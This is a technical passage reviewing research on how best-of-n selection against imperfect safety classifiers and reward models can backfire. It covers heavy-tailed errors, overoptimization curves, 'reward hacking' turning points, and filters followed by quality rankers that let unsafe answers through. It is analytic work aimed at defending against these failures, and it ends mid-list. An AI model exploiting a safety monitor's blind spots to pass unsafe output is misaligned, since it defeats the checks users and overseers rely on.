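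A limit on the scores also stops the growth. A probability can't exceed 1, and classifiers often round it. If a classifier gives 10% of candidates a score of 1.00, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 16 candidates gets the top score, and a 99.9% chance with 64. Once one does, further candidates can tie with it but not beat it. If the system breaks ties at random, the real gain from selection levels off, and the overstatement levels off at the average gap between 1.00 and the actual safety of answers with that score.

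Coarse scores have a similar effect well below the maximum. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but gave only about 20 different values. As a result, 67% of pairs tied, and two or more candidates tied for the top score on 99% of prompts.

Without rounding, a limit on the scores doesn't affect the choice, which depends only on their order. Many classifiers compute an unlimited internal score for each candidate and then squeeze the scores into the range from 0 to 1, which preserves their order. A squeezed score can be too high by at most 1, but the system still picks the same candidate, even when that candidate's internal score is the result of a huge error.

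### Heavy-tailed errors

The formula's most important assumption is that large errors are as rare as a bell curve implies. This assumption fails if the error distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential function as the size of the error increases. A classifier's errors would have a heavy tail if it occasionally overrated an unusual text by an enormous amount.

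With few candidates, the shape of the error distribution hardly matters. Viakhirev and colleagues cite a 1954 limit for independent errors with the same distribution and a finite spread σ. The largest of n such errors averages at most σ(n − 1)/√(2n − 1), which is about σ√(n/2) for large n. For four candidates the limit is 1.13σ, slightly above the 1.03σ for a bell curve. For 1,000 candidates the limit is 22.3σ, compared with 3.24σ for a bell curve.

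Many heavy-tailed error distributions follow a power law, in which the probability of an error larger than x falls like 1/x^ν. The largest of n errors then grows roughly like n^(1/ν). If ν = 3, having eight times as many candidates roughly doubles the largest error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the same eightfold increase, from 125 candidates to 1,000, raises the largest error by only about a quarter.

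Heavy tails also affect how much of the gain is real. Suppose half of all answers are safe (T = 1) and half are harmful (T = 0). To reach a score of 10, a safe answer needs an error of 9 and a harmful one an error of 10. A score of 10 is therefore good evidence of safety only if an error of 10 is much less likely than an error of 9. The table gives the chance that an answer with a given score is safe when the error is normal with σ = 1, Laplace (density falls like e^−x) or a power law (density of large errors falls like 1/x⁴).

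| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 84% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With power-law errors, a score of 100 is almost no evidence of safety, because an error of 100 is nearly as likely as an error of 99. The top-scoring candidate is then hardly safer than one picked at random, and nearly all of its gain in score comes from error.

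Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove this pattern for best-of-n in *Whether or Where?*, assuming that true value has an upper limit and the errors are independent of it. As n grows, the winner's average true value approaches the maximum with normal errors and levels off with Laplace errors. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the candidates' average, though it can rise for a long time first. In their simulations with up to 512 candidates, it rose and then fell at every noise level when the tails were heaviest. With a milder heavy tail it only rose, although their theorem implies that the gain must eventually disappear. A system that improves up to 512 candidates may therefore get worse with more.

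### The exact conditions

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved an earlier version of this result. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper is mainly about training language models with a reward model, but two of its theorems are about selection. They describe how the average true value of candidates that score above a threshold t changes as t rises.

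The gain in true value disappears if all of these conditions hold:

- T and E are independent, and T has a finite average.
- E is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. It means that for large x, the sum of two independent errors is twice as likely to exceed x as a single error is.
- T has a sufficiently lighter tail than E. For some p greater than 1, t^p · P(T > t) / P(E > t) approaches zero as t grows.

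A safety rating with a maximum always meets the last condition, because P(T > t) is zero above the maximum.

By contrast, the average true value grows without limit if T and E are independent, T has a finite average but no upper limit, and P(E > t + 1) / P(E > t) approaches zero. Normal errors meet this last condition. Neither theorem covers Laplace errors, because their ratio stays at a constant above zero and they aren't subexponential.

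Independence is essential, and unbiased scores are not enough to replace it. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true values follow a bell curve with a spread of 1. The errors are normal with a variance of 4 for candidates with true values between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The score is unbiased and the errors have light tails, but an extremely high score almost always belongs to a middling candidate with a large error, because a true value that high is much rarer. The average true value of the top scorers therefore stops rising. (The paper gives its limit as 0, but it should be 1, because a candidate with a true value near 1 needs the smallest error to reach a given score.)

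More generally, Gui and colleagues show that when score errors are normal and their size depends on a candidate's true value, best-of-n favors the candidates with the noisiest scores. If those are the least safe candidates, the winner can be worse than a random pick. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) similarly finds that selection can make results worse when wrong answers have highly variable scores.

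*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that T and E are independent and studies two specific kinds of dependence. In the first, T and E are jointly normal with covariance c, and true values vary more than errors do. True value then keeps rising with the score, and the real share of the gain is (τ² + c) / (τ² + σ² + 2c) instead of w. With τ = 2 and σ = 1, this share is 80% if c = 0, 71% if c = 1 and 88% if c = −0.5. A moderate correlation between safety and error therefore changes the size of the overstatement but not how it grows with the number of candidates.

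Their second case combines power-law errors with a dependence that makes large errors most common for candidates with low true value. The true value of the top scorers then falls to the lowest possible level, not just to the average. It falls faster when the power-law tail is lighter, so the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine how bad the result is.

High accuracy gives little protection when a score's errors follow a power law. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), a score with a correlation of 0.99 with the true goal shouldn't be used to select fewer than the top 14% of candidates, roughly best-of-7. Safely selecting the top 1%, roughly best-of-100, would require a correlation of 0.99995.

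### Do real scoring models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, which rate the quality of text. Starling 7B-alpha gave approximately normal scores to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The other, smaller model gave approximately normal scores to random strings of tokens, but Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify. Kwa and colleagues measured scores rather than errors, but a heavy-tailed error would usually make the scores heavy-tailed too. An extreme error that occurs once in a million texts would probably not show up in samples of this size.

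Gui and colleagues compared scores with whether answers were correct for 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. This suggests that the worst outcome is uncommon with a few dozen candidates, but it doesn't rule out heavy tails that would matter with thousands. Both studies tested reward models, and a safety classifier may make different errors, especially on kinds of harm missing from its training data.

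## Is the chosen answer less safe, or only less safe than its score says?

If true safety and errors both follow bell curves, the winner's score overstates its safety, but higher-scoring answers are still safer on average. The top-scoring candidate is therefore the best choice available, and each extra candidate raises the winner's expected safety.

Extra candidates can make the winner less safe only if the classifier is worse at scoring the unusual answers that appear when n is large.

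### How selection can backfire

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so an answer's chance of winning depends on its percentile, the share of the model's possible answers to the prompt that score lower. The winner's percentile averages n/(n + 1), which is 94% for 16 candidates and 99.9% for 1,000. With many candidates, the winner almost always comes from the top of the ranking, so its safety depends on how safe those few answers are.

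Suppose the share of safe answers rises steadily from 50% at the bottom of the ranking to over 99% at the 99th percentile, but only 20% of the answers in the top 1% are safe. The other 80% might be harmful answers in a style that was missing from the classifier's training data.

| Candidates (n) | Chance that the winner is from the top 1% | Chance that the winner is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 74% |
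| 4 | 4% | 87% |
| 7 | 7% | 88% |
| 16 | 15% | 85% |
| 64 | 47% | 61% |
| 256 | 92% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 20% |

Choosing the answer this classifier scores as safest cuts the share of harmful answers by more than half when there are seven candidates, but with 64, the chosen answer is less safe than one picked at random. Testing the classifier on random answers would hardly reveal the problem, because only one in a hundred would come from the group it gets wrong.

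Heavy-tailed errors can also make true safety rise and then fall, as in the earlier example with power-law errors.

### The first measured curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how much selection it takes before the chosen answers get worse. Human labels were too expensive for this, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters were trained on most of those labels. Each trained model then selected its highest-scoring answer from n candidates, and the 6-billion-parameter model graded the selected answers. As n grew, the grades first rose and then fell.

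The team described the gain over the original model's average answer with the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data and d is a distance from the original model. More exactly, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Best-of-n makes an answer at percentile u about n·u^(n−1) times as likely as it was before. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winners gives

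d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The distance is 0.80 for 4 candidates, 1.35 for 16, 2.43 for 1,000 and 3.16 for 60,000. (If scores can tie, these figures are upper limits.)

For large n, d grows roughly like √(ln n), as the expected maximum m_n does. The term αd therefore resembles the steady gain of the normal model, and −βd² is the damage from too much selection. The net gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. If it peaks at 16 candidates, it reaches zero at about 4,200.

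Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it with up to 60,000, where it successfully predicted results they hadn't used to choose it. But the formula can't hold for every number of candidates, because its value falls without limit and a safety rating has a minimum.

Larger scoring models had a smaller β, so selection could go further before the grades fell. Enlarging the model that wrote the answers had no such effect. The grades peaked at almost the same distance with a 6-billion-parameter writer as with a 1.2-billion-parameter one, although the larger writer gained less from selection. Upgrading the language model while keeping the same classifier is therefore no reason to assume that it has become safe to choose from more candidates.

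The team also showed that normally distributed errors can't explain the decline, because with such errors true quality would rise steadily with the score. They attributed the decline to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. This explanation is plausible, but the team inferred it from the shape of the curves and didn't examine which answers caused the decline.

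### What later work changed

The decline also occurs in training methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted results from such methods with the formula d(α − β ln d), which Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

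Gao and colleagues found that more training data helped, but found no simple rule for how much. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a rule that the highest true gain selection can reach grows like √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the scoring model.

They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained scoring models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each scoring model, they tried best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates on 128 new prompts and recorded the peak. For the smallest scoring model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so the results support slow growth more strongly than they support the square root. √(ln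 M) rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the gain,

τ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where τ is the spread of true quality, K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond K ≈ ln(pM), more selection can't raise this limit. Since K is roughly ln n for best-of-n, the number of candidates should grow roughly in proportion to the relevant training data.

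This theory predicts that the gain levels off rather than falls. It assumes an ideal scoring model that makes perfect use of the comparisons, so the model never ranks one group of answers above another that is better on average. The limit therefore describes what a good scoring model could achieve, and a flawed one can do much worse.

### One turning point and four patterns

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) give a theorem about the shape of such curves. It covers any selection method with a single strength setting, such as n, if a stronger setting always shifts the odds from lower-scoring answers towards higher-scoring ones. (Formally, the likelihood ratio must be strictly increasing, and its rate of change must meet a similar condition.) They conclude that average true reward then either moves in one direction as selection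 strengthens or reverses direction exactly once.

This gives four patterns, which depend on how true safety changes along the ranking.

| True safety from the lowest score to the highest | Effect of strengthening selection | Name in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Keeps helping | Monotonic improvement |
| Rises, then falls | Helps, then hurts | Reward hacking |
| Falls, then rises | Hurts, then helps | Reward grokking |
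| Falls throughout | Hurts from the start | Immediate decline |

The theorem does not hold for every bounded true reward, although it is stated that way. Suppose the lower half of the ranking is all harmful, the next 49% safe, the next 0.99% harmful and the top 0.01% safe. The chance of a safe winner is then 49% with one candidate, 92% with 7, 6% with 500 and 99% with 50,000. This curve has two turning points, even though best-of-n meets all the theorem's conditions on the selection method.

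The conclusion holds if true safety changes direction at most once along the ranking. The effect of adding candidates is a weighted sum of the slopes of true safety at each percentile, and a larger n moves the weight towards the top. The slopes then change sign at most once, so the sum does too. A real classifier might overrate several separate groups of answers, in which case the chosen answer's true safety could fall after a first peak and recover as n grows further.

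An operator may also see only the rise or only the fall in safety. At n = 1, best-of-n already averages over the whole ranking, so if safety rises with score only among the lowest-scoring answers and then falls, adding even a second candidate can make the chosen answer less safe. A system tested with a few dozen candidates may instead seem to keep improving because the decline would begin only at a few hundred.

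### Finding the turning point

Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm called HedgeTune to find the best strength setting. For best-of-n, it works as follows.

1. Collect a sample of answers, with the classifier's score and a true score for each.
2. Convert the classifier's scores to percentiles.
3. Find the n for which ∫ T(u) · (1 + n ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0, where T(u) is the average true safety at percentile u and the integral runs from 0 to 1. Round it to a whole number.

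The integral is the rate at which the winner's true safety changes with n. The factor 1 + n ln u is positive for percentiles above e^(−1/n) and negative below, so for n = 16 the boundary is the 94th percentile. Adding a candidate helps if the answers above the boundary are safe enough, compared with those below it, to make the integral positive. In the example with the misjudged top 1%, true safety peaks at n = 7.

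The method doesn't need the language model's probabilities, but it does need true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them once, from a language model acting as a judge or from a reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. If that model shares the classifier's mistakes, the calculated turning point could be too high, because both would score the overrated answers as safe.

The labels must also cover the top of the ranking. Whether best-of-100 has passed the turning point depends largely on the top 1% or so of answers, and a random sample of 1,000 labelled answers contains only about ten of those. An operator who has comparisons between answers but no true scores can still try several values of n and keep the one that does best.

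In the most realistic experiment, the team trained reward models with 44 million parameters to imitate a larger one, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. A well-chosen setting reached the peak without the later decline when true reward rose and then fell. The best setting was no selection at all when the small model consistently disagreed with the larger one. An operator who pays for human labels would have far fewer true scores.

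### Is best-of-n a poor rule?

Even with the best possible n, another way of choosing among the candidates might do better. Two theoretical papers reach opposite conclusions about this.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, judge a selection rule by the average true reward of the answers it returns. They use ε² for the scoring model's average squared error over the answers that the language model normally writes. They prove that even with a well-chosen n, best-of-n can lose true reward on the order of ε^(2/3) compared with a good reference policy, whereas the best possible method loses on the order of ε. If ε is 0.001, best-of-n can lose about 0.01 and the best possible method about 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms.

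An average over normal answers gives little weight to rare ones, but best-of-n can make a rare answer up to n times as likely. If the scores are too high by 0.1 for 1% of answers and correct for the rest, ε is only 0.01, but 100 candidates have a 63% chance of including at least one overrated answer. In general, the loss from such errors can be as large as about √n · ε. A small n keeps this loss low, but the candidates may not include the good answers, and no single value of n solves both problems.

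Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, has separate settings for the number of candidates and for caution. It calculates a cutoff from the candidates' scores, and a higher caution setting lowers the cutoff. It then goes through the answers in random order and outputs the first one it accepts. The probability of accepting an answer rises linearly from zero at the cutoff to one at the highest possible score. With the right caution setting, the loss is on the order of ε, and the guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows.

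Huang and colleagues tested both rules with up to 8,192 candidates on three sets of questions with checkable answers. The table shows how accuracy changed for the language model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
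| ArmoRM (7B) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

At this very large n, selecting with the weakest reward model gave worse answers than no selection, but selecting with either of the two strongest still improved the answers, and the alternative did no better than best-of-n with those two. The comparison also favors the alternative, because the researchers used its best caution setting but didn't tune n for best-of-n.

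Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. They judge a rule by its win rate, or how often its answer beats a random answer from the original model. They measure the scoring model's error by how often it ranks two random answers in the wrong order.

The results are compatible because win rate doesn't depend on how bad a losing answer is. Suppose the true safety of the original model's answers is spread evenly between 60 and 80. A rule that always returns an answer with a true safety of 76 wins 80% of the time. A rule that returns a 79 in 95% of cases and a 0 in the rest wins about 90% of the time, but its average safety is only about 75. The constructions in which best-of-n does badly on average reward rely on rare answers with large errors, and Sriraman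 and Block note that these hardly affect win rate. They also prove that the method from Huang and colleagues can be arbitrarily worse than another rule when judged by win rate.

Sriraman and Block argue that win rate suits chatbots because people usually judge a chatbot's answers by comparing them. Win rate seems the wrong measure for safety whenever some harms are much worse than others, because an operator would rarely accept an occasional catastrophic answer in return for many slightly better ones.

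Neither paper supports choosing a large n without tuning. Both give an upper limit on the loss that includes a term growing with n, and both describe best-of-n as vulnerable to reward hacking when n is too large.

### When answers are only safe or unsafe

Many safety labels have only two values, which favors best-of-n. If a share p of the model's answers to a prompt are safe, a perfect filter would return only those, making each 1/p times as likely as before. No safe answer has to become much more likely than the others, and Huang and colleagues prove that in this case best-of-n with a suitable n also achieves a loss on the order of ε. They suspect this is why their alternative often showed no clear advantage in experiments where answers were simply right or wrong.

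The suitable n is then roughly (1/p) · ln(1/ε), again ignoring constants. With ε = 0.05, this gives 6 candidates if half the answers are safe and 30 if a tenth are. The chance that at least one candidate is safe is then 98% and 96%, respectively. Adding more candidates makes the guarantee worse, because the set probably already includes a safe answer and is now more likely to include a misjudged one. In a less pessimistic case, such as normally distributed errors, more candidates would still help.

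The theorem from Sriraman and Block is less useful for safe/unsafe labels than it first appears. Two answers with the same label are tied, but a classifier with fine-grained scores will nearly always rank one above the other. Under the theorem's definition, this is half an error. If 90% of answers are safe, two random answers have the same label 82% of the time, so even a classifier that ranks every safe answer above every harmful one has an error of about 0.41. Ignoring constants, the theorem's limit on the loss in win rate then exceeds 1 with three candidates, and a win rate can never fall by more than 1.

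Rounding the scores to "safe" and "unsafe" removes this problem. If the system breaks ties at random, it returns a random candidate from those the classifier labels "safe", so an extreme score no longer gives a candidate an advantage. But the system also can't rank a clearly safe answer above a borderline one.

### Softer selection and fewer candidates

A system can favor high-scoring candidates without always returning the top scorer. In soft best-of-n, the probability of returning a candidate with score s is proportional to e^(ks), where k sets the strength of selection. When k = 0, every candidate is equally likely, and as k grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. For four candidates with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50 and k = 10, the probabilities are 61%, 37%, 2% and 1%.

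Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that for scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of soft best-of-n from the original model is at most

ln(n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−k))).

This never exceeds k, however many candidates the system draws, whereas ordinary best-of-n keeps moving away from the original model as n grows. Aminian and colleagues find, in both theory and experiments, that softening helps most when the scoring model is poor. When the scoring model is good, softening wastes accurate scores. In the four-candidate example, the system has a 2.5% chance of returning one of the two lowest-scoring answers. That may be acceptable if the answer is slightly dull, but not if the classifier has correctly identified it as dangerous.

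Sriraman and Block propose a rule that avoids this. The system draws a large pool of answers and returns one at random from the top-scoring 1/M, where M is a fixed number. No answer becomes more than about M times as likely as it was in a single draw, so drawing more candidates doesn't increase the danger. The operator still has to choose M, and if misjudged answers fill most of the top 1/M, the rule will mostly return misjudged answers.

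Khalaf and colleagues introduce best-of-Poisson, which makes the number of candidates random. The system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with average μ, adds one and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. The strength of selection then depends only on μ, rather than on both n and k as in soft best-of-n. If the scores are percentiles, the answers' distribution is nearly identical to the one with the highest average score for a given KL divergence. Best-of-Poisson therefore raises the classifier's score efficiently, but it doesn't correct the classifier. If μ is too high, the true safety of the answers falls, as it does in ordinary best-of-n when n is too high.

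In the earlier example with the misjudged top 1%, these methods have the following results.

| Method | Candidates | Chance of a safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 | 88% |
| Best-of-n | 1,000 | 20% |
| Soft best-of-n on percentiles, k = 8 | 1,000 | 88% |
| Random answer from the top eighth | 1,000 | 90% |

The softer rules prevent the collapse at 1,000 candidates, but they do little better than best-of-7, which needs less than a hundredth of the computation.

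Sampling fewer candidates (a smaller n) is the protection that takes the least compute, but it can leave the system with no safe answer to return. If an attack makes 90% of the model's answers harmful, the chance that at least one candidate is safe is only 34% with four candidates, compared with 96% with 30. The best n also differs between prompts, and Huang and colleagues point out that an operator may be unable to find it for each one. A single n chosen to work well on average may be too large for ordinary prompts and too small for attacks.

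### Search guided by the classifier

All these results on best-of-n assume that the model writes its candidates independently and that the classifier scores them only afterwards. But InferenceGuard, the system from Ji and colleagues, keeps the most promising quarter of its partial answers and extends them, so its scores influence what the model writes next.

Step-by-step search (beam search) can move much further from the original model than best-of-n can. Best-of-n makes an answer at most n times as likely, but keeping the top quarter can make a partial answer up to four times as likely in each round, so ten rounds could make an answer about a million times as likely. The search can therefore reach misjudged answers that would almost never appear among a few hundred independent candidates, and a turning point measured for best-of-n is not a safe limit for this kind of search. Gao and colleagues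 left beam search to future work, and Sriraman and Block leave open whether their guarantees extend to methods that use earlier results to choose what to sample next.

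## What happens when a safety filter is followed by a ranking for quality?

A system that always returns the safest-scoring candidate will often return a refusal, because few answers look safer. Many systems therefore use the safety classifier only as a filter, discarding candidates that score below a threshold and returning the highest-quality one that remains. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example from Google, a chatbot that removes candidates with low predicted safety and ranks the rest by how sensible, specific and interesting they are. Sensibleness counts three times as much as either of the other two qualities.

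An unsafe answer reaches the user if the filter passes it and the ranking then puts it first. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) calls this safety hacking and analyses how its probability changes with the number of candidates.

### A filter on its own

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested Llama Guard 3 on four collections of labelled answers. The model missed between 3.7% and 46.0% of the unsafe answers, depending on the collection. On one collection, it missed 35.6% of the unsafe answers and wrongly rejected 3.5% of the harmless ones.

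Suppose a filter has those last two error rates and 10% of a model's answers to a prompt are unsafe. Then about 3.6% of all answers are unsafe but pass the filter, and about 87% are harmless and pass. The unsafe share of the answers that pass, κ, is 3.9%. If an attack makes 90% of the model's answers unsafe, κ rises to 77%.

A system that returned a random survivor would return an unsafe answer with probability κ, however many candidates it drew. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula, which is about correct answers but applies equally to safe ones. If a share q of candidates pass the filter, the chance of returning a safe answer is

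(1 − κ) · (1 − (1 − q)^n).

The second factor is the chance that at least one candidate passes, and only this factor improves with n. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same limit for programs that must pass unit tests, because drawing more programs can't make the tests less likely to accept a wrong one. So for any one prompt, if 4% of the survivors but 20% of the returned answers are unsafe, the ranking caused the difference.

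### How ranking changes the odds

For a given prompt, let A(t) be the probability that a single candidate is a safe survivor with a quality score above t. Let B(t) be the probability that it is an unsafe survivor with a quality score above t. If the candidates are independent, Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of an unsafe choice is at least

(1 − A(t))^n − (1 − A(t) − B(t))^n

and at most

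1 − (1 − B(s))^n + (1 − A(s) − B(s))^n.

If at least one unsafe survivor scores above t and no safe one does, an unsafe answer must win, so the probability of this is the lower bound. If at least one safe survivor scores above s and no unsafe one does, a safe answer must win, so the upper bound is one minus the probability of this. The bounds hold for every t and s, so one can pick the levels that make them tightest.

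Suppose 1% of all candidates are unsafe survivors with higher quality scores than any safe survivor. If t is the highest quality score among safe survivors, A(t) is 0 and B(t) is 0.01, so the lower bound is 1 − 0.99^n. The chance of an unsafe choice is at least 15% with 16 candidates, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500.

The quality scores of safe and unsafe survivors usually overlap, and the outcome then depends on how many of each are expected near the top. On average, nA(t) safe and nB(t) unsafe survivors score above t. If nA(t) is 0.1 and nB(t) is 3 for some t, the chance of choosing an unsafe candidate is at least 86%. If the two values are swapped, that chance is at most 15%.

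An unsafe choice becomes almost certain as n grows if there are levels t_n for which nA(t_n) approaches zero while nB(t_n) grows without limit. This condition means that unsafe survivors have the heavier upper tail of quality scores. If safe survivors have the heavier tail in the same sense, the upper bound approaches zero and ranking removes nearly all unsafe choices.

The condition compares the two tails, so it can hold even when neither is heavy in the sense used for power-law errors. Wachi and colleagues show that it holds for bell-shaped errors if the quality model's errors have a larger spread for unsafe survivors than for safe ones and true quality has a limited range. The condition may hold for only some prompts. If it holds for 5% of them, the overall rate of unsafe choices will eventually be at least about 5%.

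### Why a small average error is not enough

Wachi and colleagues construct a case with two possible answers. The model writes a safe answer with probability 1 − ε and an unsafe one with probability ε. The classifier scores the safe answer correctly but gives the unsafe one exactly the threshold score b, which is enough to pass. The two answers are equally good, but the quality model rates the unsafe one higher by a small amount ξ.

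Both models are accurate on average. The root-mean-square error is b√ε for the safety score and ξ√ε for the quality score, or about 0.03 and 0.003 when ε = 0.001, b = 0.95 and ξ = 0.1. But the system returns the unsafe answer whenever it is among the n candidates, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^n, or about 95% for 3,000 candidates.

As with ordinary best-of-n, such a rare answer barely affects the average error. Making ε smaller only raises the number of candidates at which the problem appears, which grows like 1/ε. For a fixed n, however, a low enough ε does protect the user, because the system can't choose an unsafe survivor it never drew. The chance of an unsafe choice is at most nε, or 1.6% for 16 candidates in this example. An operator therefore needs to compare the rate of false acceptances with 1/n.

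### A simulation with known answers

To test the tail condition, Wachi and colleagues simulated three types of answer.

| Type of answer | Share of candidates | Safety score | True quality | Spread of quality error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, passes | 39% | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe, passes | 1% | 0.90 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Correctly rejected | 60% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The filter's threshold was 0.8, so on average 2.5% of the candidates that passed were unsafe. When the system returned the passing candidate with the highest quality score, the share of unsafe choices rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192. The average true quality of its choices fell from 0.786 to 0.200, which is the quality of the unsafe type. When the system chose at random among the passing candidates, the unsafe share stayed near 2.5%.

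The reversal happens because the unsafe survivors have a higher expected maximum score. A set of 8,192 candidates contains about 3,195 safe survivors, and the highest-scoring of them scores about 1.5 on average. The set contains only about 82 unsafe survivors, but their errors have five times the spread, so the highest-scoring of them scores about 2.6 on average.

When Wachi and colleagues gave the quality model an error spread of 0.2 on both safe and unsafe survivors, unsafe choices disappeared by 32 candidates. Unsafe survivors made up 69.7% of choices at 8,192 candidates when the spread for that group was 0.6. So drawing many candidates was harmless in the simulation unless the quality model was noisier on the unsafe survivors.

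### The experiment with language models

Wachi and colleagues then tested the rule on 714 prompts from three public collections of harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, generated 256 answers to each. Llama Guard 3 filtered out answers with a safety score below 0.95. A reward model called Beaver ranked the rest for quality, and HarmBench's classifier classified the chosen answer as safe or unsafe. All the rates exclude cases in which no candidate passed the filter.

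With Beaver, the share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. When the team replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the same answers, filter decisions and safety labels, the share fell instead, to 6.8%.

An unsafe answer can be chosen in two ways. Either all the answers that pass the filter are unsafe, or some are safe but an unsafe one ranks highest for quality. Wachi and colleagues measured the two cases separately.

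| | 1 candidate | 256 candidates, Beaver | 256 candidates, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only unsafe survivors | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Unsafe beats safe | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| All unsafe choices (rounded separately) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

A larger set of candidates is more likely to include a safe survivor, so the first kind of failure became rarer. It was equally common with both reward models because it doesn't depend on the ranking. The whole difference between 13.4% and 6.8% comes from how often each reward model ranked an unsafe survivor above every safe one.

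The rise from 9.1% to 13.4% is harder to interpret than the difference between reward models. Cases where no candidate passes the filter become rarer as n grows, so the rates for 1 and 256 candidates may weight prompts differently. Wachi and colleagues avoided most of this problem by also comparing Beaver's choices with randomly chosen candidates that passed the filter at the same n. The gap widened as n grew.

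They repeated the experiment with ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google, as the filter and Beaver as the ranker. Unsafe choices rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. With standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points, that rise is weak evidence by itself, but the split between the two kinds of unsafe choice changed as it had before. Cases where only unsafe candidates passed the filter fell from 12.1% to 1.0%, and cases where the ranker chose an unsafe candidate over a safe one rose from zero to 13.8%.

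### Why the two reward models differed

Beaver's preference probably comes from its training. For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to rank pairs of answers independently for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained Beaver only on the helpfulness rankings and a separate cost model on the harmlessness rankings. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-structured answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness, even though the refusal is safer. A model trained on such rankings should give high scores to harmful answers that comply with the request.

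*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes training Skywork on many kinds of preference, using 26 million pairs of answers selected from more than 40 public sources. The version that Wachi and colleagues used was right 82.8% of the time on a test of choosing the more harmless answer, so it probably gives lower scores to some of the harmful answers that Llama Guard misses. Wachi and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their score distributions fit it. Unsafe survivors were relatively more common than safe ones at high Beaver scores, and relatively less common at high Skywork scores.

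If this is right, a quality model that ignores harm by design is the riskier choice after a filter, because no later step can catch the filter's mistakes. LaMDA's ranking has this weakness in principle, since a harmful answer can be sensible, specific and interesting.

A hard threshold also discards any difference in safety between answers that pass, such as one that scored 0.96 and another that scored 0.999. The method from Chittepu and colleagues keeps using that difference because it subtracts a weighted safety penalty from the quality score.

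### Constrained pessimistic sampling

Wachi and colleagues propose a rule that limits how strongly the ranking can favour any candidate that passes the filter. The rule resembles InferenceTimePessimism, Huang and colleagues' cautious alternative to best-of-n, but applies only to these candidates.

1. Discard the candidates below the safety threshold. If none remain, return no answer.
2. Clip the quality scores of the m survivors to a fixed range of width R, so that an extreme score counts no more than the top of the range.
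3. Find the cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over the survivors equals 1.
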